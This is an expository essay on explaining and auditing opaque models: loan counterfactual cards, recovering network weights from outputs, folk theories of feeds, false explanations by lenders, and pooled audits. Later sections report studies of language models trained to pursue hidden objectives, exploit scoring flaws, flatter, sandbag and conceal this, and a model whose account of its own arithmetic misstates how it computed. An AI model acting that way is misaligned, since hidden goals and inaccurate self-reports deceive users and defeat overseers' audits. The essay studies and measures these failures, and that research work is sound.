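Günther and colleagues start from what people are likely to assume when they are given a counterfactual. A 32-year-old earning $50,000 a year has $4,000 in her account, and her bank tells her that she would have got a loan with $14,000. She plans to save the other $10,000 over two years. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her chances, and that the answer will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that people much like her would get similar advice. With a complicated model, any of these assumptions can be wrong. Günther and colleagues prove that people can learn nothing reliable about the model's behaviour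 from a counterfactual if even slight changes to both the suggested details and the person's current ones can make it fail.

Their sample card uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this will work as long as she does not open a current account and her other relevant details stay the same, and that her housing makes no difference. It also describes similar applicants who would get the same advice.

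The invented lender could write a better card than most because its rule is simple. It could tell the refused applicant that a third year at her address will be enough if she still earns at least €30,000 and misses no more payments. It could add that earning more or staying longer can only help, but that if she moves, her years will restart at zero and she will need €45,000. With that warning, she might have negotiated a better salary before taking the job in the other city.

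For SHAP, the card shows a doctor how much the prediction can change when a patient's age changes, based on the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor learns that age's SHAP contributions are a poor guide to how the model uses age. Disclosing this is honest, but it may leave the doctor with a useless explanation.

Cards guard against misreading better than against manipulation. The lender writes the card, so it can still choose which counterfactual to include. The sample card also includes a warning that changes in other details, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, "may alter the loan decision". A lender could use a warning this vague to excuse almost any later refusal.

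However, a precise card commits the lender to a claim that others can check. If the refused applicant waits a year, meets every condition on the card and is refused again, she has evidence that the card was wrong or that the lender has changed its rule. An auditor could check without waiting, by running a thousand invented applicants who meet the conditions through the scorer and seeing whether it approves them all. If the lender had sent only the sentence about the third year, they would have much less to test.

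Nobody yet knows whether applicants would read the cards correctly. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Xuan and colleagues doubt that disclosing an explanation's limits is enough, because an explanation leaves out too many things and people may not know how to apply the warnings. They would rather combine explanations that cover each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual and a chart of the most important inputs, but they have not tested this either. The lender could test both approaches on real applicants by asking what they plan to do next and checking whether it would get them the loan.

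## What outputs can and cannot reveal about a mechanism

An auditor who runs a thousand invented applicants through the lender's scorer learns how it treats those thousand. To work out how the scorer reaches its results, she has to do three things, and she can go wrong at each. First, she has to infer the function from the outputs she has seen. The function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, including those for all the applicants she never tried. Second, she has to infer the mechanism from the function. The mechanism is the set of internal parts and steps that compute the function. Third, if the mechanism is a neural network, she has to turn its weights into a description that a person can understand.

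### Four queries, or one refusal

Suppose the auditor sees the scores and knows that each one is a weighted sum of income, missed payments and years at the current address, plus a constant that may be zero. She has four unknown numbers to find, the three weights and the constant, so four queries (inputs she chooses in order to see the outputs) are enough.

| Invented applicant | Score | What the auditor learns |
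|---|---|---|
| No income, no missed payments, no years | 0 | Nobody gets fixed points |
| €10,000, no missed payments, no years | 2 | €10,000 of income earns 2 points |
| No income, one missed payment, no years | −3 | A missed payment costs 3 points |
| No income, no missed payments, one year | 1 | A year earns 1 point |

She can now work out anyone's score, including the refused applicant's 5. If a lender shows scores to everyone who fills in an online form, a rival who guesses that the rule is a weighted sum can therefore work out the weights too. The auditor has to choose her queries well. If none of her four applicants had missed a payment, she could not work out how many points a missed payment takes off. She also needs the pass mark. If it is a whole number from 1 to 100, she can find it with seven yes-or-no decisions, because each one can halve the range that is left.

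An auditor can learn less from decisions alone than from decisions with scores. If the lender scaled its three multipliers and its pass mark by ten, it would approve exactly the same people. From decisions alone, the auditor can therefore work out that a missed payment counts as much as €15,000 of income, as the car dealer did, but cannot work out that it subtracts 3 points.

The refused applicant has only one decision to work from. Suppose she knew that the pass mark was 6, that nobody got fixed points, and that each of the three multipliers was a whole number from −5 to 5. That leaves 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible rules. Her refusal rules out the 448 that would have approved her, so 883 remain. One of these gives 5 points for each missed payment and no points for anything else.

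The auditor's four queries worked because she knew what kind of rule to expect. If the lender also gave 50 extra points to anyone who had lived at their address for exactly seven years, she would see the same four scores, and her predictions for those people would be wrong. To rule out every such exception, she would have to test every possible applicant. With incomes in whole euros up to €200,000, up to ten missed payments and up to 50 years at an address, there are more than 112 million of them.

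If she did try them all, she would know the function, but the scorer could still be either a weighted sum or a lookup table, a stored list of all 112 million applicants and their scores. Each applicant would get the same score either way, so she could not find out which it is with further queries.

### Recovering a network's weights from its answers

In one respect, neural networks are easier to work out from their outputs than one might expect. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, studied networks in which each unit adds a fixed number, called a threshold, to a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an S-shaped curve called tanh. He proved that, under certain conditions, perfect knowledge of such a network's outputs determines the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight and threshold. The only ambiguity left is trivial,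 since the outputs stay the same if someone swaps two units in the same hidden layer along with their connections, or reverses the sign of every weight and threshold that involves one hidden unit.

Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch how the proof works for a network with one input, t. They let t be a complex number, which may include multiples of i, the square root of −1. The curve they use, tanh(x/2), is smooth for ordinary numbers but shoots off to infinity when x is πi, 3πi, 5πi and so on. A first-layer unit with weight w and threshold θ therefore shoots off to infinity at

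t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ) / w, for every whole number m

These points form a row, evenly spaced 2π/w apart. The spacing gives the size of the weight w, and the row's position gives the threshold θ. With w = 2 and θ = 1, for example, the spacing is π and the row sits at −0.5. Units in later layers add more of these points, which cluster around those from the layer before. A mathematician can count the layers by counting the levels of clustering, and then work out the weights one layer at a time.

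The conditions exclude networks in which some weights have no separate effect on the outputs. If two units in a layer are identical, they send the same number to the next layer, so the outputs depend only on the sum of the weights the next layer gives them. Weights of 1 and 4 would have the same effect as weights of 2 and 3. Networks with randomly chosen weights almost always meet the conditions, and *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) proves similar results under milder conditions.

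An auditor could not use Fefferman's theorem directly, because she would need exact outputs for infinitely many inputs. Researchers later studied what she could learn from fewer. Many networks use a simpler unit, the ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output bends wherever such a sum crosses zero. For instance, a first-layer unit with the sum 2x − 3y − 1 causes a bend along the line 2x − 3y = 1, so anyone who finds the line knows the unit's weights up to sign and scale. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that an outsider can often use these bends to recover a whole network, including its architecture.

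*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many queries are enough to determine the function. If the outputs depend smoothly enough on the inputs and on q parameters (technically, if the function is analytic), 2q + 1 randomly chosen queries almost always suffice. The lender's weighted sum has four unknown numbers, so this general result gives nine queries, although four well-chosen ones are enough. For a network with a million weights, it gives about two million. Someone who can also record what every unit does needs far fewer. If that network has 500 inputs and four layers of 500 units, 501 queries are normally enough to recover the weights themselves, as long as the units use a suitable curve such as tanh.

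For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of queries is always enough. Three ReLU units can produce an output that is zero everywhere except for one narrow peak. A lender could use such a peak to penalise incomes between €31,200 and €31,800, and an auditor who tried every multiple of €1,000 would miss it. This is compatible with the 2019 result, since a search for bends can often succeed without being certain to find them all. An auditor may also be satisfied with an approximation. If she tries enough random applicants, any network of the same design that agrees with the lender's on all of them will probably be close to it on average for similar applicants, but it could still be wrong about someone who earns €31,500.

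An auditor who can only look at real applications may also be unable to tell different scorers apart. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) finds that many different weight settings can be almost equivalent on the inputs a network receives, even in designs where units can't simply be swapped. This is partly because real inputs tend to vary together. If every applicant had been with her bank for as long as she had lived at her address, a scorer that counted years at the bank instead of years at her address would produce the same results as the lender's. To tell the scorers apart, the auditor would have to invent an applicant for whom the two numbers differed.

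All of these recovery results assume that the outputs come from a particular kind of network. That is often reasonable, for instance when a vendor has published its model's design and kept only the weights secret. Sarangi and colleagues mention two 2026 studies on recovering the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, from their answers to queries. But the methods can mislead when the assumption is false. A lookup table filled with a tanh network's outputs would give the same answers as the network at every input it covered, and an auditor who applied these methods to the table would confidently recover network weights, even though the table has none.

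### Tests that never end

Edward F. Moore described the problem in more general terms in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states, in which the current state and the input determine what happens next. For example, a lamp with a push button could have two states, on and off, and switch between them at each press. It could also cycle through four states, with the lamp lit in the first and third. Someone who only presses the button and watches the lamp cannot tell which kind it is. Moore showed how to find the smallest machine that behaves in a given way, but the actual machine may have more states.

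He also proved that no finite experiment can rule out every machine that would behave differently later. If she presses the button a hundred times, she cannot rule out that the lamp counts the presses and will fail at the hundred-and-first. Similarly, the lender's program could raise the pass mark after its ten-thousandth application, and an auditor who checked only the first thousand would miss the change.

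If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will establish how it will behave. These are again assumptions about what is in the box, which the tester must get from somewhere other than the outputs. The experiment also establishes only the behaviour, so the lamps with two and four states would remain indistinguishable.

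### Two networks with the same answers

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a pair of networks small enough to check by hand. The first has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule correctly 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The input is the state of unit 1 at the start, and the output is its state two steps later.

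Without mistakes, the output would always match the input. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 have each combined unit 1's starting state with those of two other units. At the second step, unit 1 combines these three results, so its own starting state is counted three times and each of the others twice. Counting a state twice doesn't change whether the total is odd or even, so the output depends only on unit 1's starting state, which is the input. With the mistakes, the output matches the input about 57.8% of the time.

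The second network is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2. Each copy is right about 69.7% of the time. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303², or again about 57.8%. Someone who sets the input and reads the output two steps later will get the same statistics from both networks, however often she repeats the test.

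Inside the first network, every unit influences every other, while in the chain signals travel only one way. He and colleagues quantify this difference using integrated information, which is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the chain. (A contested theory identifies this measure with consciousness, but they use it only as a hard case for measurement.) Recording from one interior unit is enough to tell the networks apart. If the first network is the real one, this gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials, while recording from all four units takes about four trials.

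The pair is a weaker example than the weighted sum and the lookup table in one respect, because the two networks match only at a delay of two steps. An outsider who could read the output after one step or three would see a difference without inspecting the inside of either network. He and colleagues prove that every such network with feedback has a one-way twin at any delay the tester fixes in advance, built by adding a copy of all the units for each step. A different delay may again expose the twin. Testers who always look at a system in the same way can therefore mistake one kind of network for the other.

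### How much evidence a test provides

He and colleagues also measure how hard it is to establish a claim about a mechanism, such as "this network has feedback". Take all the mechanisms for which the claim is false, and find the one whose results look most like the real ones in the best experiment available. The "information distance" is the average amount of evidence per trial that separates it from the real mechanism. If the distance is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is D, a test that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs on average at least

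ln(1/α) / D

trials, where α is the risk of wrongly asserting the claim that the tester will accept.

Suppose a unit is on in 90% of trials, and would be on in 50% under the closest mechanism that makes the claim false. The distance between the two distributions is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For a 5% risk, the tester divides ln(1/0.05), which is about 3, by this distance and finds that she needs at least about eight trials. If the unit would be on in 80% of trials under the alternative mechanism, the distance falls to 0.037 and she needs at least 82. If it would be on in 90%, the distance is zero and she needs a different experiment.

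Partial access to a system's internals may not be enough to identify its mechanism. In one four-unit network, He and colleagues left a single unit unrecorded and found that values of integrated information as far apart as 0 and 1.13 bits fitted the recordings equally well, however many recordings they made. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, they could distinguish such cases by setting one of the hidden units themselves. An auditor who gets a log of some internal values may therefore learn less than one who can change a single value.

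### Thirty networks that all got it right

These small networks are artificial, so it matters whether training also produces different mechanisms with the same behaviour. He and colleagues trained 30 networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence of 0s and 1s was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find the units that carried the count, researchers had a network read two different beginnings of a sequence, such as 100 and 110, in separate runs. They then copied the values of some units from the second run into the first and let the network read the rest of the sequence. If it answered as though it had read 110 from the start, those units carried the count. The smallest group that produced this result in more than 90% of cases had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one.

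The networks' perfect accuracy therefore did not show how many units carried the count. However, the group sizes may make the networks look more different than they are, because they depend on the 90% cut-off. In one case, a little more training moved the best group of three past the cut-off, so the size fell from four to three while accuracy stayed the same. Equal accuracy also does not strictly mean that the networks compute the same function. They produce probabilities, and someone who saw these might notice differences that are not visible in the answers alone.

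Language models gave similar results. He and colleagues gave six models of the GPT-2 family unfinished sentences in which two people go to a shop and one of them, named again, hands a drink to someone. The right ending is the other person's name, and the models preferred it in at least 98.9% of cases. In OpenAI's original model, the smallest group of attention heads (components that pass information between words) that carried the answer had three heads. In the other five models, which differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training, it had two.

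Some such questions can still be answered. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven larger language models and established 220 of them by intervening inside the models. One kind of claim was that some group of at most three heads carries the answer. The easiest claim took 32 interventions and the hardest about 45,000. But showing that one group of three heads is enough does not rule out that another group would be enough too.

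### Many accounts of one open network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether full access to a network leads to a single account of how it works. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every part.

One study searched a neural network for circuits, which are subnetworks that still perform the network's task when everything else is removed. It found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

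Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a procedure and looking for it in the network. There are many procedures for computing XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers took two candidate procedures and looked for units that might hold their intermediate results. They tested each match by altering these units and checking whether the output changed exactly as the procedure predicted. They found 159 ways of matching a procedure to the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each procedure.

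The network does have a definite mechanism. Méloux and colleagues knew all 18 of its connection weights and could follow every calculation from input to output. Access to the weights got them past the problem of the lookup table, but they still could not determine which description of those calculations was right.

The trouble arises partly because the test for circuits is lenient. Suppose either of two clerks at the lender could process an application alone. An auditor who sent each of them home in turn would learn that either one is enough, but not which of them handled a particular file. Similarly, a circuit that works alone may do little when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. However, the test for procedures is already stricter, and 159 accounts still passed it.

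When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. They acknowledge that these are toy networks and that large language models may be different. The GPT-2 results are somewhat more encouraging. Among the 14 most influential heads in each of the six models, He and colleagues found only one smallest group that carried the answer. But they established only where the answer was, not how the model worked it out.

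Méloux and colleagues point out that having several accounts of how a network works may be good enough for an engineer who wants to predict or change what it does. It is a bigger problem for someone who has to tell a loan applicant which procedure the lender applied to her, because two accounts can pass the same tests and still describe different procedures.

### Are some mechanisms more probable?

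An auditor rarely needs proof. She could reply that a weighted sum is far more probable than a table with 112 million entries, and that this is good enough. She would be right about the lender, but her judgment of which is more probable would not come from the outputs.

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, A and B:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outputs if A is true ÷ probability of the outputs if B is true)

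Suppose the auditor initially thinks a weighted sum is a thousand times more probable than a table that stores the same scores. Either would certainly produce the scores she sees, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds are still a thousand to one after 112 million queries. Her confidence in the weighted sum comes from what she knows about how people write programs.

If all the scores an auditor sees fit a simple formula, they are very strong evidence against a lookup table that someone filled in arbitrarily. If each entry in such a table could equally well be any of 100 scores, the chance that ten given entries would all fit the formula is one in 100¹⁰. But a programmer might have filled in the table by running the formula once for every possible applicant and saving the results, so that the program could look up scores quickly. The scores are no evidence against that table, because it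 was bound to fit the formula. Outputs change the odds between two mechanisms only if the auditor would have expected different outputs from them.

He and colleagues prove a similar result about tests. When the information distance is zero, a test that asserts a claim at most 5% of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5% of the time when it is true, however many trials are run.

Prior odds about a system's mechanism can come from looking inside similar systems. Nineteen of the 30 networks that tracked odd and even needed three units to carry the count. Someone who trained another network the same way could reasonably bet that it would also need three, at odds of a little under two to one. Those odds would come from the researchers' examination of the first 30 networks, and perfect answers from the new one would not improve them.

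Simplicity is another common reason to prefer one mechanism, and it favours the weighted sum over the table. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one account of the XOR network, and they doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different account merely because it involves one more unit. Training rewards a network for right answers, and there may be several equally simple ways to get them.

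The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's explanation of how it reached an answer, since that explanation is also an output. The explanation is evidence for a mechanism only if a chatbot that worked differently would have been less likely to write it.

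## What people infer from outputs in practice

Many people who read a social media feed every day have some idea of what it puts at the top, even though they don't know its formula. A mental model is the picture a person uses to predict what a system will do, and it need not match how the system works inside. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can use without understanding how it cools. The car dealer's formula for predicting the lender's decisions is an unusually good mental model.

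A folk theory is an informal, usually incomplete belief about how a system works, and it may include beliefs about what the system's owners want. Researchers have collected folk theories of social media feeds for about a decade. According to Popowski and colleagues, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found in 2016 that people strongly favored theories about engagement, meaning likes, comments and similar reactions. In a 2017 study, Michael DeVito and colleagues looked at people who resisted Twitter's move away from a chronological feed. Some believed the algorithm shows whatever the platform wants users to see. People can use that belief to explain any feed after seeing it, but not to predict which of two posts will come first. In a 2021 study, some TikTok users thought the algorithm held back people with certain identities.

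Users share theories about how platforms rank posts, and often hold several that conflict. Early studies focused more on what users believed and how those beliefs affected them than on whether the beliefs were correct. Their accuracy would have been hard to check, since platforms seldom explain exactly how their ranking works.

### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Popowski and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the algorithms themselves. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each one of 25 ranking algorithms, so each algorithm had about 50 participants. Participants looked at a feed of political posts from Twitter/X that showed the text, the date, and the numbers of likes, replies, reposts and views. Nobody told them anything about the algorithm. The feed began with six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and participants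 could add more posts.

After at least a minute, they practised on ten pairs of new posts, guessing which post the algorithm would rank higher and learning each time whether they were right. They then did 30 pairs without feedback and earned a small bonus for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth.

The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it was what the paper calls "available", "compact" and "aligned". An available algorithm ranks by a concept familiar enough to come to mind. A compact one uses a single concept, or several that people can think of as one. An aligned one applies the concept in the same way the person does. Some of the 25 show how an algorithm could meet or fail each condition.

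| Posts ranked by | Familiar | Single | Applied the same way | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Highest of all 25 |
| Severe toxicity, as scored by a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 80% or more |
| Likes minus 20 × reposts, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes | 60% or less |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes | 60% or less |
| Most likes, with some posts moved at random | Yes | Yes | No | Just over 60% |
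| A mixture of pronouns, word length and punctuation | No | No | Yes | 60% or less |

Five algorithms met all three conditions, and people predicted them correctly 85% of the time on average. For the other 20, the average was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The least predictable of the five reached 79.6%, and the most predictable of the 20 reached 61.6%. Meeting just one or two of the conditions made no statistically significant difference.

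The complexity of the computation seems to have mattered little. Three of the five predictable algorithms used large neural networks to judge toxicity, writing quality or whether a post presented facts. Yet hardly anyone worked out that a feed depended on the number of commas, though counting them takes a few lines of code.

The experiment made prediction easier than it would be on a real platform. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so participants never had to compare posts with similar ranks. Real users also seldom see the posts that an algorithm ranks low. But participants had only about 20 minutes to learn, while real users have months.

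Some of the failures were also built into the study, because in five of the 20 unpredictable algorithms the researchers had moved some posts at random, and nobody could have predicted those moves. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions. In an earlier version of the study, they had classed a ranking by likes divided by views as too complicated to count as a single concept, but people predicted it significantly better than chance. Many of these people were using other theories that happened to give the right answers, and accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts for which those theories no longer worked. They left this algorithm out of the final study, partly because using two features seemed a borderline case. The large gap in accuracy is good evidence that the three conditions matter together, but weaker evidence that people always need all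 three.

The invented lender's rule would be another borderline case. Income, missed payments and years at an address are all familiar, but people may not think of them as one thing and would probably weigh them differently from the lender. Popowski and colleagues tested only feeds and suggest trying hiring and insurance next. A refused applicant has a harder task than their participants did, because she has only one decision to learn from and no practice round.

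### Right predictions from wrong theories

Participants also described how they thought their feed worked. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave a description that matched the algorithm closely or completely, and 125 of these had seen one of the five predictable algorithms. (The paper reports that this was 61% of the people who saw those five, but with about 50 people in each group, it would be closer to half.) Participants whose description matched completely predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with an average of 55% for those whose description was entirely wrong.

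But about 8% of all participants got at least 80% of the pairs right even though their description matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. In the posts used for the ranking by likes, a ranking by replies, reposts or views would have given the right answer for every pair, so someone who believed that replies decided the order would never have found out that she was wrong. One participant always put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although her feed was ranked by the formula with likes, reposts and views. Two others predicted a ranking by first-person pronouns almost perfectly by marking down any post that was 15, 16 or 17 days old.

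These three people were wrong about the function, since a new batch of posts could have contradicted their rules, just as a buyer with a higher income contradicted the car dealer's first rule. Even a participant who correctly wrote "the most toxic posts come first" had not found the mechanism, because they could not say how the program recognised toxicity.

When people guessed wrong, they usually guessed something familiar. Among participants whose feed did not depend on engagement, 44% thought it did, and 19% wrongly thought the time of posting mattered. More than 50 participants said they had added features to their theory after practice questions contradicted it. They seldom said how the features combined, so almost any result could fit. A refused applicant who blames "my income, or my age, or maybe the move" has a theory of this kind. Any later decision by the lender would fit it, and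 she can't tell from it which of the three to change.

### The bouncer's reasons

The participants in that experiment had to guess, but nobody gave them false reasons. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) argue that a refused loan applicant cannot find out on her own whether the reason she receives is true. They compare the lender to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their white shoes. A man he turns away knows that his own shoes are white, but can't see whether the bouncer lets in other people with white shoes.

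Suppose the invented lender secretly refuses everyone over 60. A 63-year-old earns €40,000, has never missed a payment and has lived at her address for two years. She would score 8 + 2 = 10, well above the pass mark, but the lender refuses her. It then looks for an innocent rule that would have produced the same refusal, and writes to her: "We refuse anyone who has been at their address for less than three years." This explanation is false, even though she can check that she has lived there for two years and that the lender refused her.

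The lender can always find such a rule. For example, it can use one that refuses only people with exactly her income, payment record and years at an address. Every rule that ignores age can be paired with another that reverses all its decisions, and one rule in each pair refuses her. So exactly half of the possible rules that ignore age would refuse her, and the lender can explain whichever of these sounds best.

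Le Merrer and Trédan call this a "public relations attack". Their proof applies to any system that gives yes-or-no decisions, including a neural network, and to someone who has only one decision and one explanation to go on. An honest letter and an invented one can look the same to that person, however carefully she reads them. The proof does not show that lenders often lie.

### When applicants compare notes

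Two applicants can learn more by comparing the lender's decisions than either could alone. Suppose a 58-year-old with the same income and clean record as the 63-year-old, and two years at his address, gets a loan. His approval contradicts the general rule in the lender's letter to the 63-year-old.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an "incoherent pair" if they match in every feature that the lender admits to using but get different decisions. If a system relies on a hidden feature, at least one such pair must exist, and none exist otherwise. Anti-discrimination associations use the same idea when they send people who differ only in skin colour to a club.

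In real cases, unlike in the proof, the lender may have changed its rule between the two applications or recorded somebody's details wrongly. An incoherent pair would therefore give the applicants good reason to demand an answer from the lender, but they would need more pairs before they could blame age.

To see how hard such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data covering 1,000 customers. They took 50 customers and gave each of them the employment details, sex and marital status, age, and status as a foreigner of each of the other 49. On average, this changed 4.25% of the decisions. Changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. If p is the chance that a pair is incoherent, the number of pairs that a tester needs for a 99% chance of finding at least one is

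n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This gives about 106 pairs when all four details change and about 1,700 when only sex and marital status change. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which are the numbers for 99.9%.) A company could easily notice and block someone who sent that many applications.

These numbers are high because the networks made little use of the four details. Stronger discrimination can be detected with fewer pairs. Suppose a lender approves 60% of younger applicants, but would approve only 48% of the same people if they were over 60. If being older never helps anyone, 12% of pairs are incoherent, and about 36 pairs are enough to detect the discrimination. If the lender would approve only 30% of them, 13 pairs are enough. A consumer organisation could test that many pairs, even if no single applicant could.

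Le Merrer and Trédan therefore suggest that users pool what they observe. They mention a study by Chen and colleagues, who used 43 Uber accounts to investigate the company's surge pricing. Pooling works best when the explanations are definite. If a lender says "we refuse anyone who has been at their address for less than three years", one approved applicant who moved more recently than that can refute it. An American refusal letter that only names "length of residence" is much harder to refute, because the lender may well have approved someone who had moved just as recently but earned more.

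Checking explanations is also harder for a group that can't send testers and has to rely on real cases. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study a group that collects people's decisions together with the explanations they received. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that holds for people within a certain range, as LIME's does. To check the rule, the group needs other people within the same range. If the range covers one applicant in 1,000, then 5,000 pooled cases will contain only about five. If the rule is wrong about a tenth of the people in that range, there is still a 59% chance that it fits all five.

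Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed roughly doubles each time the range halves. With many inputs, the ranges can become tiny. In an example they constructed, a weighted-sum explanation either gets at least a sixth of the people in its range wrong or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of everyone, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one person in nine with three inputs and less than one in a billion with 20.

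They conclude that groups of users can never check such explanations, and that someone with more access to the model has to do it. "Never" seems too strong for a lender whose model uses three inputs, and they accept that people can check some explanations when the data has few inputs. Their pessimism looks justified for images, or for a scorer with hundreds of inputs. Their framework leaves out SHAP because SHAP contributions do not come with a definite range.

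An auditor who can choose her own queries does much better. *XAudit* (2022) studies auditors who receive an explanation with each answer, and shows that one counterfactual can be enough to tell whether a model that adds up weighted inputs depends on a particular feature. The closest counterfactual by straight-line distance changes every input that has a nonzero weight. For the applicant who was one point short, it would be about €1,430 more income, 0.21 fewer missed payments and 0.07 more years at her address. She couldn't act on this advice, but an auditor could see from it that all three inputs count. If age were also an input and had not changed, the auditor could see that it doesn't count. The test fails if the lender makes up the counterfactual.

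People who pool their data have to share details of their finances. To protect candidates, the hiring dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues built showed results only for whole groups and hid the results of groups that were too small. This is sensible, but members of a small minority may then be unable to check how a system treats them. The study also gives some idea of who benefits from pooled data, since only the time participants spent on the task significantly predicted whether they found the most disadvantaged group.

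### Auditors who search for hidden behaviour

Professional auditors have more time and access than a group of applicants. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal that it did so. Four teams with different access to the model then tried to discover its hidden objective, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much the differences in access mattered. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

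People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some versions flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

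The agent could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each case, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the model under investigation. The best tool gave that model pieces of plain text to continue, without the usual conversation format.

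One of these tools had the model write what a user might say next. Some models then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated researchers from different companies. The agent found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs with this tool, but rarely with chat alone.

White-box tools helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

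The auditor did best without looking inside the models, which makes sense because it only had to find out what each model did and in which situations, not how. For someone a model treats unfairly, knowing what it does and when may matter more than knowing how it works.

The percentages also don't settle which tools are better. The agent sometimes had good evidence from inside a model and failed to use it. One white-box tool pointed to competitive programming when a model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more out of the same tool. The gains from the best black-box tools came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Behaviour learned this way may be easier to draw out by having the model continue a text. On the hardest models to audit, no tool beat plain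 chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit could copy some of the agent's methods. The agent reliably noticed flattery just by chatting, and she might too. She would be much less likely to discover that the chatbot treated Anthropic's researchers differently, unless she thought to pretend to be one. Most chatbot users also cannot make the model continue plain text or write the user's side of a conversation.

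A patient has even less information when a program predicts her health, because she sees only her own prediction. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor that looks for planted flaws in such programs can invent any number of patients and get an exact prediction for each one.

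## Whether a language model's stated reasons reveal what produced its answer

Sarkar argues that when a user asks a chatbot how it reached an answer, the reply may have no connection with the process that produced the answer. To check this, researchers must already know something about that process. The two main ways to learn about it are to trace the model's internal activity and to deliberately introduce something that influences the answer.

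### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Individual units in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They traced how the features influenced one another on the way to an answer, then changed features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

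The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95 because it is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. When the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes. The model's explanation is partly right, since it does combine the 6 and the 9, but it does not get the tens digit by carrying.

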